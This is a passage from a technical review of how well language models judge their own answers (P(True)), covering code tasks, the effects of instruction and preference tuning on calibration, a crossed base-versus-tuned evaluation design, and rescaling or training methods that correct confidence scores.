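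SStubs has no tests, so a repair counted as correct only if it matched the original fix exactly.

P(True) gave some information about whether short, self-contained functions were correct, but almost none about single lines in real projects. On HumanEval, P(True) had a skill of 0.14 and the probability of the whole completion had 0.15. On MBPP, the figures were 0.11 and 0.07. For the single lines, the probability of the whole completion still had a skill of 0.07 after the same fitting.

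Before any fitting, written percentages had a lower skill score than P(True) on all five sets. On line completion, they scored −0.92 and P(True) scored −0.15. The model rarely wrote a low percentage, even though only a third of the completions passed their tests.

Spiess and colleagues also recorded the probability of "True" without dividing by the total for "True" and "False". On the two repair sets, this undivided score was hardly better than always answering 0.2, with a skill of 0.05 on one set and −0.01 on the other. Its ECE was low, at 0.04, but the undivided score can only be lower than P(True), and when a model is right a fifth of the time, lower scores are closer to its actual accuracy whatever they are based on.

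Graded examples helped only when they resembled the new problem. For line completion, the prompt included five earlier completions, each marked true or false. Randomly chosen examples raised ECE from 0.15 to 0.21. Examples chosen because their text was similar to the new problem lowered it to 0.10 and raised skill to 0.08. Choosing similar examples requires a large pool of graded completions from the same kind of work, which a new task doesn't have.

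Some code studies use the name P(True) for a measure that involves no self-judgement. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) samples several programs for a task, runs the tests on each, and defines P(True) as the fraction that pass. It describes this measure as better calibrated than self-evaluated confidence, which is unsurprising because the measure counts correct programs. It also requires tests, so users can't rely on it to decide whether to trust a program that has none.

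Voss cites Ma and Zhao (2025), who found an AUROC of 0.524 when a model gave a yes-or-no verdict on its own SQL. None of the studies in this section tested plain arithmetic. TableBench's numerical questions come closest, but they also require the model to find the right cells before calculating.

### What differences between these results can show

Comparisons between tasks are safest when one study gave the same model the same prompt on both. In one such comparison, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.886 on ARC-Challenge and 0.667 on TruthfulQA. A good result on one task is therefore poor evidence that P(True) will work on another, even if both are multiple-choice exams.

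Comparisons between studies are much weaker than comparisons within one. Sonnet's 0.959 on trivia and Llama 3.3 70B's 0.568 on Wikipedia tables come from different models, tasks, prompts and ways of reading the score, and only the trivia study had researchers reread every rejected answer. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

Comparing tuned models with unrelated untuned ones doesn't show the effect of tuning either, because such comparisons can give opposite results. Phalod also tested Phi-2, a small model that Microsoft released without RLHF. On ARC-Challenge, its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.759 and an ECE of 0.064, far below the ECE of every tuned model in that study. This comparison suggests that tuning harms calibration.

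Spiess and colleagues measured P(True) on HumanEval and found an expected calibration error of 0.45 for CodeGen2, a 16-billion-parameter code model without instruction tuning, compared with 0.19 for the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5. This suggests that tuning helps, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and ability. CodeGen2 solved only 23% of the HumanEval problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 65%.

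It's also doubtful that these tasks were held out. WikiTableQuestions was published in 2015, and Voss notes that NVIDIA lists it among the fine-tuning datasets for its Nemotron-4 340B model. Voss considers TableBench, published in 2025, partial protection against this problem, since the models are less likely to have seen its questions.

P(True) had its largest calibration errors on TableBench. Tuned models may be more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but TableBench is also much harder. The models got 27% to 37% of its questions right, compared with 67% to 75% on WikiTableQuestions. A model that calls nearly all of its answers true will look far more overconfident on the harder set, whether or not it has seen the questions before.

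## Comparing a base model with its own tuned version

CodeGen2 and GPT-3.5 differ in too many ways for their scores to show what tuning does. A base model and the chat model built from it are a much better pair because they share their architecture and pretraining. If each model answers the same questions and judges its own answers with P(True), the difference between their AUROCs or calibration errors still combines four effects of tuning. The tuned model writes different answers, gets a different share of them right, expects a chat format that the base model never trained on, and may score even the same answer differently.

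A change in accuracy alone can make the tuned model look miscalibrated. Suppose the base model gets 50% of the questions right and the tuned model 70%, and that tuning did not change how the model judges an answer. Scores that were calibrated on the base model's answers would be too low on the tuned model's answers, because the odds of an answer being right have risen by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)/(0.5/0.5)\approx2.3$. An answer that scored 0.50 should now score 0.70, so the tuned model would look underconfident.

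The answers can also become harder to judge, as they did with larger base models, so AUROC can fall even if the judge has improved.

### The crossed design

A crossed design separates these effects by having each version of the model judge both sets of answers. The researcher collects answers to the same questions from the base model and the tuned model, then asks each of them for P(True) on all the answers. Kadavath and colleagues did this with base models of different sizes. With a base model and its tuned version there are four combinations, shown here with made-up AUROCs:

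| Answers from | Judge | AUROC | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0.70 | Self-evaluation before tuning |
| Base model | Tuned model | 0.78 | Minus the first row, the effect of changing only the judge |
| Tuned model | Base model | 0.62 | Minus the first row, the effect of changing only the answers |
| Tuned model | Tuned model | 0.70 | Self-evaluation after tuning |

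The tuned model judges either set of answers better than the base model does, by 0.08, but its own answers are harder for either model to judge, also by 0.08. These differences cancel when each model judges only its own answers, so both score 0.70 and tuning appears to make no difference.

Let $A_{wj}$ be the AUROC when model $w$ wrote the answers and model $j$ judged them, with $B$ for base and $T$ for tuned. The change in self-evaluation splits into two parts:

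$$A_{TT}-A_{BB}=\underbrace{(A_{TT}-A_{TB})}_{\text{change of judge}}+\underbrace{(A_{TB}-A_{BB})}_{\text{change of answers}}$$

The researcher could equally measure the change of judge on the base model's answers, as $A_{BT}-A_{BB}$. If the two measurements differ, the gap between them shows whether judging one's own answers is special:

$$(A_{BB}+A_{TT})-(A_{BT}+A_{TB})$$

This value is zero in the table. If the tuned model's AUROC on its own answers were 0.64 instead of 0.70, the value would be −0.06, meaning that the two models are worse at judging their own answers than each other's. We would expect a negative value if a model rates its own mistakes as especially plausible. The trained judges in *Generalized Correctness Models* had no advantage on their own answers, so there is little reason to expect a positive value.

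The design adds little compute to two ordinary self-evaluations, because it needs no more answers and only twice as many verdicts, each one token long. It also extends to more than two versions. With Tülu 3, for example, a researcher could cross the Llama 3.1 base model with the versions released after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and see at which stage the judge changes.

### Keeping the comparison fair

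Each judge needs a prompt that suits it. A base model does best with plain text and solved examples, while a tuned model was trained with a chat template. But if the prompts differ, the measured difference between the judges includes the effect of the prompts. The researcher can check how much this matters by also giving the tuned model the base model's plain prompt, which tuned models can usually handle. The researcher should choose the wording for each judge on separate questions, since choosing the best of several prompts on the test questions favours whichever model got more attempts.

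Every answer should also go in the user's turn. Tuned models assign a higher P(True) to answers in their own turn. If the tuned model's answers stayed there while the base model's answers went in the user's turn, this effect would look like it came from the model having written the answers.

Both models' answers should also have the same format. A base model that has seen a few examples writes "Thomas Jefferson", while a chat model may write a full sentence and offer further help, and a judge could respond to this difference in style. For trivia and arithmetic, the researcher can extract the short answer from each reply before asking for a verdict. For code, they can remove everything except the function.

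Greedy decoding is the simplest way to get comparable answers. At temperature 1, a tuned model may mostly repeat its most likely answer, while the base model also produces unlikely ones that are easier to reject.

Question difficulty is harder to control. It can raise a judge's AUROC even if the judge ignores the answers. One remedy is to use only questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Each judge then sees the same right answer and the same wrong answer to each question, and the researcher counts how often it gives the right one the higher P(True). The researcher should count the questions the base model got right separately from those the tuned model got right, in case a judge prefers its own answers.

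### Matched tests of P(True)

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of P(True) on matched pairs in *Truth in Contrast*. They tested 12 pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model whether short factual statements were true or false, using about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages, about half of them true. They report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. But the statements came from a dataset, so the test compares how well the models judge claims that neither wrote.

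Tuning and the chat template both lowered the AUROC. Srey and colleagues give the clearest figures for a score of their own, which measures how likely the model finds a statement $y$ after a prefix that calls it true, compared with a prefix that calls it false:

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\log q(y\mid\text{true})-\log q(y\mid\text{false})}{L}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for the statement, $L$ is the statement's length in tokens, and the researchers average the quantity in brackets over five wordings of the prefixes. The AUROC of this score was 0.736 for base models with plain prompts and 0.652 for tuned models with the chat template. P(True) had a larger drop in AUROC, which must therefore have been over 0.08.

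This is the best available evidence that tuning makes a model worse at ranking claims by P(True), but it has limits besides the origin of the statements. The comparison changes the weights and the prompt format together, so some of the loss comes from the template. It also averages over languages in which performance differs a lot. Across all the models, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.744 in English and 0.628 in Thai.

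The effect on calibration was mixed. For the new score, ECE improved from 0.140 to 0.088, but AUROC fell. When half the statements are true, a score that shrinks toward 0.5 has a lower ECE but carries less information, and the researchers suspect this happened in their Hindi and Thai results. P(True) itself had an average Brier score of 0.269, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get, though it ranked statements better than chance.

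The study also shows that a chat template can distort a base model's scores. Srey and colleagues recorded the probability of "True" without dividing by the total for both verdicts. For base models, this undivided score had an ECE of 0.203 with a plain prompt and 0.453 with a chat template. The second figure is close to the 0.5 that a score near zero for every statement would give, probably because the base models put their probability on other tokens. Using a chat template for both versions to make the comparison fair would put the base model at this disadvantage.

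In the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, both versions of each model also judged the same exam options, and the tuned versions had a higher ECE on average. The evidence from base and tuned versions judging the same supplied claims therefore suggests that the tuned versions have worse calibration on an exam and worse ranking on short statements.

Xie and colleagues come closer to P(True) proper, because their models judged their own answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA questions. However, their experiment has no base model. It starts from the tuned Qwen3 4B and trains it further with ordinary next-token training, DPO, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each reply relative to others for the same prompt. Next-token training raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less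 reliable. The training data covered all seven tasks and included practice at the self-evaluation question, so nothing in this test was held out. Four of the seven tasks also measured confidence by the probability of the answer, not by a verdict on it.

The crossed design would need both AUROC and calibration for P(True) on the models' own answers in trivia, reading, arithmetic and code, and none of these studies reports both measures for all four.

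### Choosing among its own answers

A different experiment does use both versions' own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers to each question from a model at temperature 0.7, showed them to the same model, and asked it to pick the best. They compared the accuracy of the picked answers with that of an answer drawn at random from the same list. A model that can judge its answers should do better than the random draw. Because every choice is among answers to the same question, the model gains nothing from knowing which questions are hard.

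The table gives the gain in percentage points for the five Llama models with both a base and a chat version.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, chat | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | −16.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.2 | −5.9 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.1 | +0.6 | omitted | omitted |

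The study reports identical accuracy figures for the two versions of Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.

On GSM8K, the Llama 2 chat models chose worse than a random draw, and the largest lost 5.9 points. Its base version gained 2.2 points with a p-value of 0.12, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.9 points. If the chat model's result is about as noisy, its loss is three standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance.

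A smaller gain doesn't by itself mean worse judgement. Take two answers per question, and let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right. If the model picks the right one with probability $c$, its gain is

$$d\left(c-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $c=0.6$, the gain is 4 points if the answers split on 40% of questions, and 1 point if they split on 10%. A tuned model whose sampled answers agree more often therefore gains less. This may be why Llama 3 70B gained so little on GSM8K after tuning, when 92.2% of its sampled answers were right. But agreement between answers can't explain a loss of 5.9 points. If the answers split on 30% of questions, that loss requires $c\approx0.30$, which means the model picked the wrong answer more than twice as often as the right one on those questions.

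Part of the loss may come from the scoring. When a model's reply didn't name one of the listed answers, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of its worst answer. They say the rate of such replies was often below 5%, which could account for a few points at most. A similar failure may explain the Llama 2 7B base model's 16.9-point loss on TriviaQA, which looks far too large to be ordinary bad judgement.

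Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve the Llama 2 chat models' results with better prompts. Tripling the number of solved examples reduced the 70B model's loss on GSM8K to 3.9 points but increased the 13B model's to 6.8. Replacing the wrong candidates with obviously wrong ones helped a lot. For GSM8K, the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100, and for TriviaQA they used correct answers to other questions. The models could evidently follow the instructions, and had trouble mainly in judging mistakes they would make themselves.

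Tuning affected the two generations of Llama differently. On GSM8K, the chat version did worse than its base version for all three Llama 2 models, by 2.2 to 8.1 points. For Llama 3 8B, the chat version did better by 4.6 points, and for Llama 3 70B the difference was half a point. On TriviaQA, the chat version did better for some Llama 2 models and worse for others. The researchers had expected tuned models to do better because instruction-tuning data contains many tasks that involve choosing among options, but their results didn't support this.

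This test measures something close to P(True), but the model picks one answer from a list instead of scoring each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues say that scoring the candidates one at a time made little difference. The test can't measure calibration. Because the base and tuned versions each choose among their own answers, it also can't separate a change in the answers from a change in how the model judges them.

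### Lost knowledge or a stretched scale

Some researchers think tuning makes a model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and others think it only distorts the probabilities the model reports. A single correction applied to all the probabilities can fix the distortion, but it can't restore a lost ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

Two results suggest that preference tuning damages self-evaluation and does not only stretch the scores. The AUROC fell in the 12 pairs that Srey and colleagues tested, and all three Llama 2 chat models chose badly among their own GSM8K answers. Stretching could not produce either result, because it changes neither the AUROC nor which answer in a list scores highest. The fall in AUROC is also especially hard to attribute to a change in the answers, because both versions judged identical statements. If raters preferred confident and agreeable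 replies whether or not they were true, the tuned model may have learned to treat a fluent answer as a good one, and its verdict would then depend less on the facts.

This argument can fail in two ways. A stretch extreme enough to round many scores to 1 would also lower the AUROC by creating ties, and comparing log-odds instead of rounded probabilities would show whether that happened. The template also accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

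Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment made it fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. When Qwen3 4B judged its own TriviaQA answers, its AUROC was 0.829 and its ECE 0.255, so it ranked its answers well but its confidence was poorly calibrated. Across the models in the study, confidence dropped toward zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level. This suggests a stretched scale, since multiplying the log-odds by a large number would produce such a steep curve and keep the answers in the same order.

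This evidence is weaker on the most important point because it comes only from tuned models. An AUROC of 0.829 after tuning is good, but the base version of Qwen3 4B might have scored 0.87 on the same answers. Before-and-after comparisons that report only calibration can't settle the question either, because both views predict that tuning hurts calibration. The best-known of these comparisons is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Only the developers of closed models could run the crossed design on them, but they have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports or model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

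The pure version of the stretching view is probably wrong for supplied statements, because it predicts no loss of AUROC. The evidence is mixed for large models judging their own answers. On GSM8K, tuning barely changed how much Llama 3 70B gained by choosing among its answers, but it turned Llama 2 70B's gain into a loss.

### Which stage of tuning does the harm?

In both views, tuning is a single step, but studies that measured confidence between its stages reached different conclusions about which stage is responsible. Of these studies, only the one by Xie and colleagues used a form of P(True), and it started from a model that was already tuned.

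Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute worse calibration to instruction tuning. They tuned the base model LLaMA 7B for three passes through either Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, about 11,000 exchanges written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF with PPO to the Alpaca version. At each stage they measured the ECE of the model's token probabilities on the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter in MMLU.

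Instruction tuning generally raised the expected calibration error (ECE), more with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and longer tuning raised it further. RLHF then caused no significant additional increase, even after three passes.

Next-token training on instruction data can harm calibration even though it minimises the same loss as pretraining, which rewards calibrated probabilities. One possible explanation is that the model memorises the replies in the dataset. Suppose an instruction has three equally good replies but the dataset contains only one of them. The calibrated probability for that reply is 1/3, but a model that sees it in every pass can lower its training loss by memorising it and moving the probability towards 1. Zhu and colleagues found results consistent with this account. They also suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its replies, which were generated from only 175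 human-written examples, resemble one another.

Tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, limited the harm to calibration. The ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as tuning went on. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated than the base version after one pass over Alpaca with LoRA.

The RLHF step also used LoRA, which restricted how much the weights could change, whereas the first stage retrained them fully. This weakens the conclusion that RLHF is harmless. RLHF also started from a model that instruction tuning had already damaged, so there may have been less left for it to damage. The reward was based on GPT-4's rankings of replies rather than on human ratings.

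Nakkiran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their three versions of Mistral 7B, in which calibration worsened at the DPO stage, as their theory predicted. However, they measured agreement among sampled answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities. Their wider comparison covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size, while many of the tuned ones were not, and the tuned ones were typically overconfident. But that comparison used finished chat models, which had been through several stages of tuning.

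| Study | Starting model | Confidence measure | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, base | Token probabilities | Usually worse | No significant further change (PPO with LoRA) |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base | Agreement among samples | Still fairly well calibrated | Much worse (DPO) |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, tuned | Answer probabilities and yes/no verdicts | Better | Worse (DPO) |

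The third row doesn't clearly resolve the tie. That model's next-token training used correct solutions it had written itself, along with practice at judging answers, which is very different from teaching a base model to hold a conversation. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with its own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when the researchers used the original GSM8K solutions instead. The same training objective can therefore help or hurt depending on where the examples come from.

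The results are compatible if calibration depends on the amount and variety of data in instruction tuning and on the strength of the update in preference tuning. A small, repetitive instruction set can harm calibration, and a strong update toward preferred replies can harm it more. The three studies don't rule out either kind of harm, and none isolates the effect of RLHF with human raters on a current model.

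### When the same models give different results

A comparison of the same base and tuned models can give opposite results depending on how the researcher measures confidence. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2 72B, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured confidence as the probability of each option's full text, of its least likely token, or of the letter in front of it.

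When they used ECE and the whole text, tuning improved calibration in some cases, such as OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage. Then they switched to static calibration error, or SCE, and in the same cases the error rose or hardly changed. ECE looks only at the option the model prefers, while SCE checks the probabilities of all $K$ options:

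$$\text{SCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{mk}|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_{mk})-\text{conf}(B_{mk})\big|$$

where $B_{mk}$ is the set of questions on which the probability of option $k$ falls into bin $m$.

Tuning can lower ECE while raising SCE. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, and its preferred option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before tuning, it gives the preferred option 0.60 and splits the rest evenly. After tuning, it gives the preferred option 0.70, the runner-up 0.30 and the other two 0. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0 because the top score now matches the accuracy. If the preferred options are spread evenly over the four letters, SCE rises from 0.05 to 0.10, because the runner-up's score is now 0.20 too high and the last two options' scores are each 0.10 too low.

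With SCE and the letter method, tuning made calibration worse for all seven models on every benchmark. Oh and Hwang consider this the stricter test, because the options in an exam like MMLU may differ by a single digit, which makes the probabilities of their full text hard to tell apart. The letter method is also the closest of their methods to P(True), which takes a verdict from a single position and applies to wrong options as well as right ones. With the least-likely-token method, however, tuning slightly improved calibration for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two benchmarks, reducing SCE by 1% to 6%, so the finding of consistent harm depends on the scoring method.

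In Oh and Hwang's data, with the letter method and SCE, OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in error on every benchmark and Qwen2 72B the smallest, which supports the idea that the tuning recipe matters. They attribute this consistent order to the developers' tuning data and algorithms, since the models have similar architectures. Size could also contribute, although the error rose more for Llama 3 70B than for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

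Whether a tuned model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the task. Nakkiran and colleagues tested tuned models that reasoned in writing before answering. The models were underconfident on school maths problems from GSM8K and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but the share of samples giving that answer was lower than its accuracy.

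The timing of the measurement matters too. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained the tuned model Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths problems in three ways: next-token training on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them. Their confidence score is high when the model concentrates its probability on few next tokens. They measured it before, during and after the model's reasoning.

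The table shows two of these readings, averaged over four maths benchmarks. The AUROC measures how well the score before reasoning predicts whether the model will solve a problem. The last two columns give the accuracy of a majority vote over all the model's solutions and of a majority vote over only the most confident tenth.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote over all solutions | Vote over the most confident 10% |
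|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Next-token training | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the worst score of all before reasoning, but after reasoning it gave the only score that clearly improved the vote, by 5.4 points. The same filter lowered the vote by about 5 points for each of the other two trained models. Next-token training did best during reasoning, when Li and colleagues abandoned low-confidence solutions early. The distilled model's confidence was useful near the start of a solution but later became misleading, with wrong solutions sometimes scoring higher than right ones.

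The AUROC of 0.320 also shows why a bad score shouldn't be treated as proof of lost knowledge. On a benchmark of 500 problems the AUROC was 0.255, which would become 0.745 if the order of the scores were reversed. The reinforcement-learning model's first-token confidence still carried information about which problems it could solve, but it tended to be higher on the problems the model got wrong. Neither a loss of knowledge nor a simple stretch of the scale describes that, since a stretch never reverses the order. The model ranked best of the four when its confidence was read from finished solutions, but someone who read its confidence only before it started to reason would have concluded that reinforcement learning had ruined it.

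## Correcting miscalibrated scores, and whether the correction carries to a new task

A poorly calibrated P(True) is still useful if it ranks answers well, because researchers can use graded answers to fit a rule that converts the raw scores into calibrated probabilities. If a new task has no graded answers, the rule has to come from other tasks and may not suit the new one. The two main ways to correct scores are to rescale them after the model produces them and to train the model on graded answers until its scores improve.

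### Dividing by one temperature

Temperature scaling replaces each score with $p_i=\sigma(\ell_i/T)$, where $\ell_i$ is the log-odds of answer $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from it. To choose $T$, the researcher takes a set of graded answers, with $y_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and minimises the log loss:

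$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

This is the same loss that makes next-token training favour calibrated probabilities. It has only one number to fit, so it needs few labels.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of an RLHF model to correct its calibration. Anthropic had tuned the model to be a helpful and harmless assistant, starting from the same base models used in the rest of the study. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, which didn't surprise the researchers because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. They had seen the same pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where an RLHF model scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

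A temperature of 2.5 worked for three evaluations, so one temperature can sometimes carry from task to task. But this is weak evidence about P(True). The researchers present the result alongside their multiple-choice and True/False tests, in which the answers came with the questions, so the model wasn't judging its own answers. They don't explain how they chose 2.5, and if they chose it using the same three evaluations, none of them was held out. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

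The formula from Korbak and colleagues helps to show when one temperature should be enough. For the verdicts "True" and "False", it gives the tuned model's log-odds as

$$\ell=\ell_0+\frac{r(\text{True})-r(\text{False})}{\beta}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the starting model's log-odds. Suppose the reward favours whichever verdict the starting model already preferred, in proportion to its log-odds, so that the difference in reward is $c\,\ell_0$. Then $\ell=(1+c/\beta)\,\ell_0$, and dividing by $T=1+c/\beta$ undoes the change exactly. Now suppose the reward also includes a fixed bonus $b$ for "True", perhaps because raters like to hear that something is right. The log-odds become $(1+c/\beta)\,\ell_0+b/\beta$, and no temperature can remove the added constant. Developers rarely reward True/False verdicts directly, so this is only a picture of what could go wrong.

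In an invented example, a model gives 50 of its answers a score of 0.8 before tuning, and 40 of them are right. It gives another 50 a score of 0.3, and 15 of them are right. Tuning then multiplies the log-odds of "True" by 2.5. On a second task, the model starts with the same scores and numbers of right answers, but tuning also adds 1.5 to the log-odds.

| Scores | Higher group | Lower group | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
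|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, both tasks | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Task 1, after tuning | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.218 |
| Task 1, divided by 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Task 2, after tuning | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.205 |
| Task 2, divided by 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.198 |

On task 1 the division restores the original scores, but on task 2 it barely lowers ECE. It brings the higher group's score closer to the true rate of 80%, but it moves the lower group's score from 0.35, which was nearly right, to 0.44. Even a temperature fitted to task 2, about 3.3, would give scores of 0.82 and 0.45 and an ECE of 0.09.

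### When the scores also need a shift

A temperature can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model scores all its answers above 0.5 on a task where it is usually wrong, the best a temperature can do is bring every score down to 0.5.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fitted a temperature on answers set aside from a mixture of 16 datasets, none of which involved programming, and applied it to P(True) on 62 easy programming problems. Mistral 7B, a base model, solved 17 of the problems, and its ECE after scaling was 0.70. Giving every program a score of 1 would have produced an ECE of 0.73. If all of Mistral's scores were above 0.5, no temperature could have brought the ECE below 0.23. The study reports the ECE only after scaling, so we can't tell whether scaling reduced or increased the error.

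Platt scaling, which Spiess and colleagues used on code, fits an offset as well as a multiplier. In the invented example, dividing the log-odds by 2.5 and then subtracting 0.6 would fully correct the scores on task 2. But that offset is specific to task 2, so fitting it requires graded answers from that task.

It doesn't take very many if the multiplier carries over. The best-fitting offset is then the one that makes the average score equal the share of right answers. Its standard error is roughly

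$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\overline{p(1-p)}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of graded answers and the bar denotes an average over them. In the example that average is 0.185, so the standard error is 0.52 with 20 graded answers, 0.23 with 100 and 0.10 with 500. The offset we need to detect is 0.6. Twenty answers can't reliably distinguish it from zero, but 100 usually can. A base model can get similar information from graded examples in its prompt.

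Labels can also save computation. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*) studied models trained to describe another model's internal activations. They found that rescaling the probability of a single answer worked as well as measuring agreement among 20 sampled answers.

Rescaling does not help when the ranking is poor, because it keeps the answers in the same order unless the multiplier is negative. A negative multiplier would repair scores that tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, as they were for the model that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. But knowing to use one requires graded answers from the same task, and it would reverse the ranking on a task where right answers already tend to score higher.

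### Training on graded answers

Training can improve the ranking because it changes what the model computes. To get P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole base model, along with the extra output, to predict what share of its 30 sampled answers to a question were right. The table gives Brier scores for the 52B model, trained either on TriviaQA alone or on every task listed except GSM8K.

| Task | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
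|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions from GitHub | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained score ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score wasn't far below the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Since the ranking carried over and only the scale was wrong, rescaling the scores with some graded arithmetic answers could probably have fixed most of the problem. On Lambada, neither the ranking nor the scale carried over. The scores were far too low, and raising them all would have cut the Brier score a great deal but left the AUROC at 0.606.

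Adding arithmetic, Lambada and code to the training data improved AUROC and the Brier score on those tasks, but those tasks were then no longer held out. GSM8K was the only task missing from both training sets. Its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so training on a wider mixture helped on a task outside the mixture. Its Brier score also improved, although Kadavath and colleagues call that score somewhat misleading here, because the model got most of the questions wrong and gave them low scores.

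The direction of the calibration error on GSM8K also changed with the training tasks. The trivia-trained score was mostly too low, while the score trained on four tasks was too high. A researcher therefore can't assume that shifting a trained score in the same direction will correct it on a new task.

P(IK) was trained only on bare questions, but it also responded sensibly when prompts included articles or hints. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across TriviaQA, a relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), but less than hints that led to the right one. Hints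 copied from a different problem lowered it. These comparisons show which way the scores moved, but not whether the new scores were calibrated.

### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues used a training method closer to P(True). Their model is given a question and a proposed answer, and chooses "i" if the answer is wrong or "ii" if it is correct. They trained it to choose the right label and took the probability of "ii" as the score. To limit the damage to the rest of the model, they used LoRA and added a penalty for moving its predictions for the answer text away from the original model's. The penalty cut the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and barely changed the AUROC (0.702 without it and 0.716 with it).

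They trained on about 20,000 answers from the 16 datasets, which included science exams, reading questions and maths. The main test was MMLU without its answer options, so the model had to write its own answer. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on all 20,000. The weakest of the Llama and Mistral models they tried ranked its answers better after training than the best one did without it.

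These results are averages over three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) and their chat versions, so they don't show whether training works equally well on base and chat models.

The trained scores did carry over to some unfamiliar material:

- **Subjects:** The training data had almost no questions about social sciences, but the scores were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects.
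- **Format:** A model trained on multiple-choice questions could judge written answers, and the reverse. Going from multiple choice to written answers was harder.
- **Unanswerable questions:** The trained models gave lower scores to answers to questions with no known answer than the untrained P(True) did.

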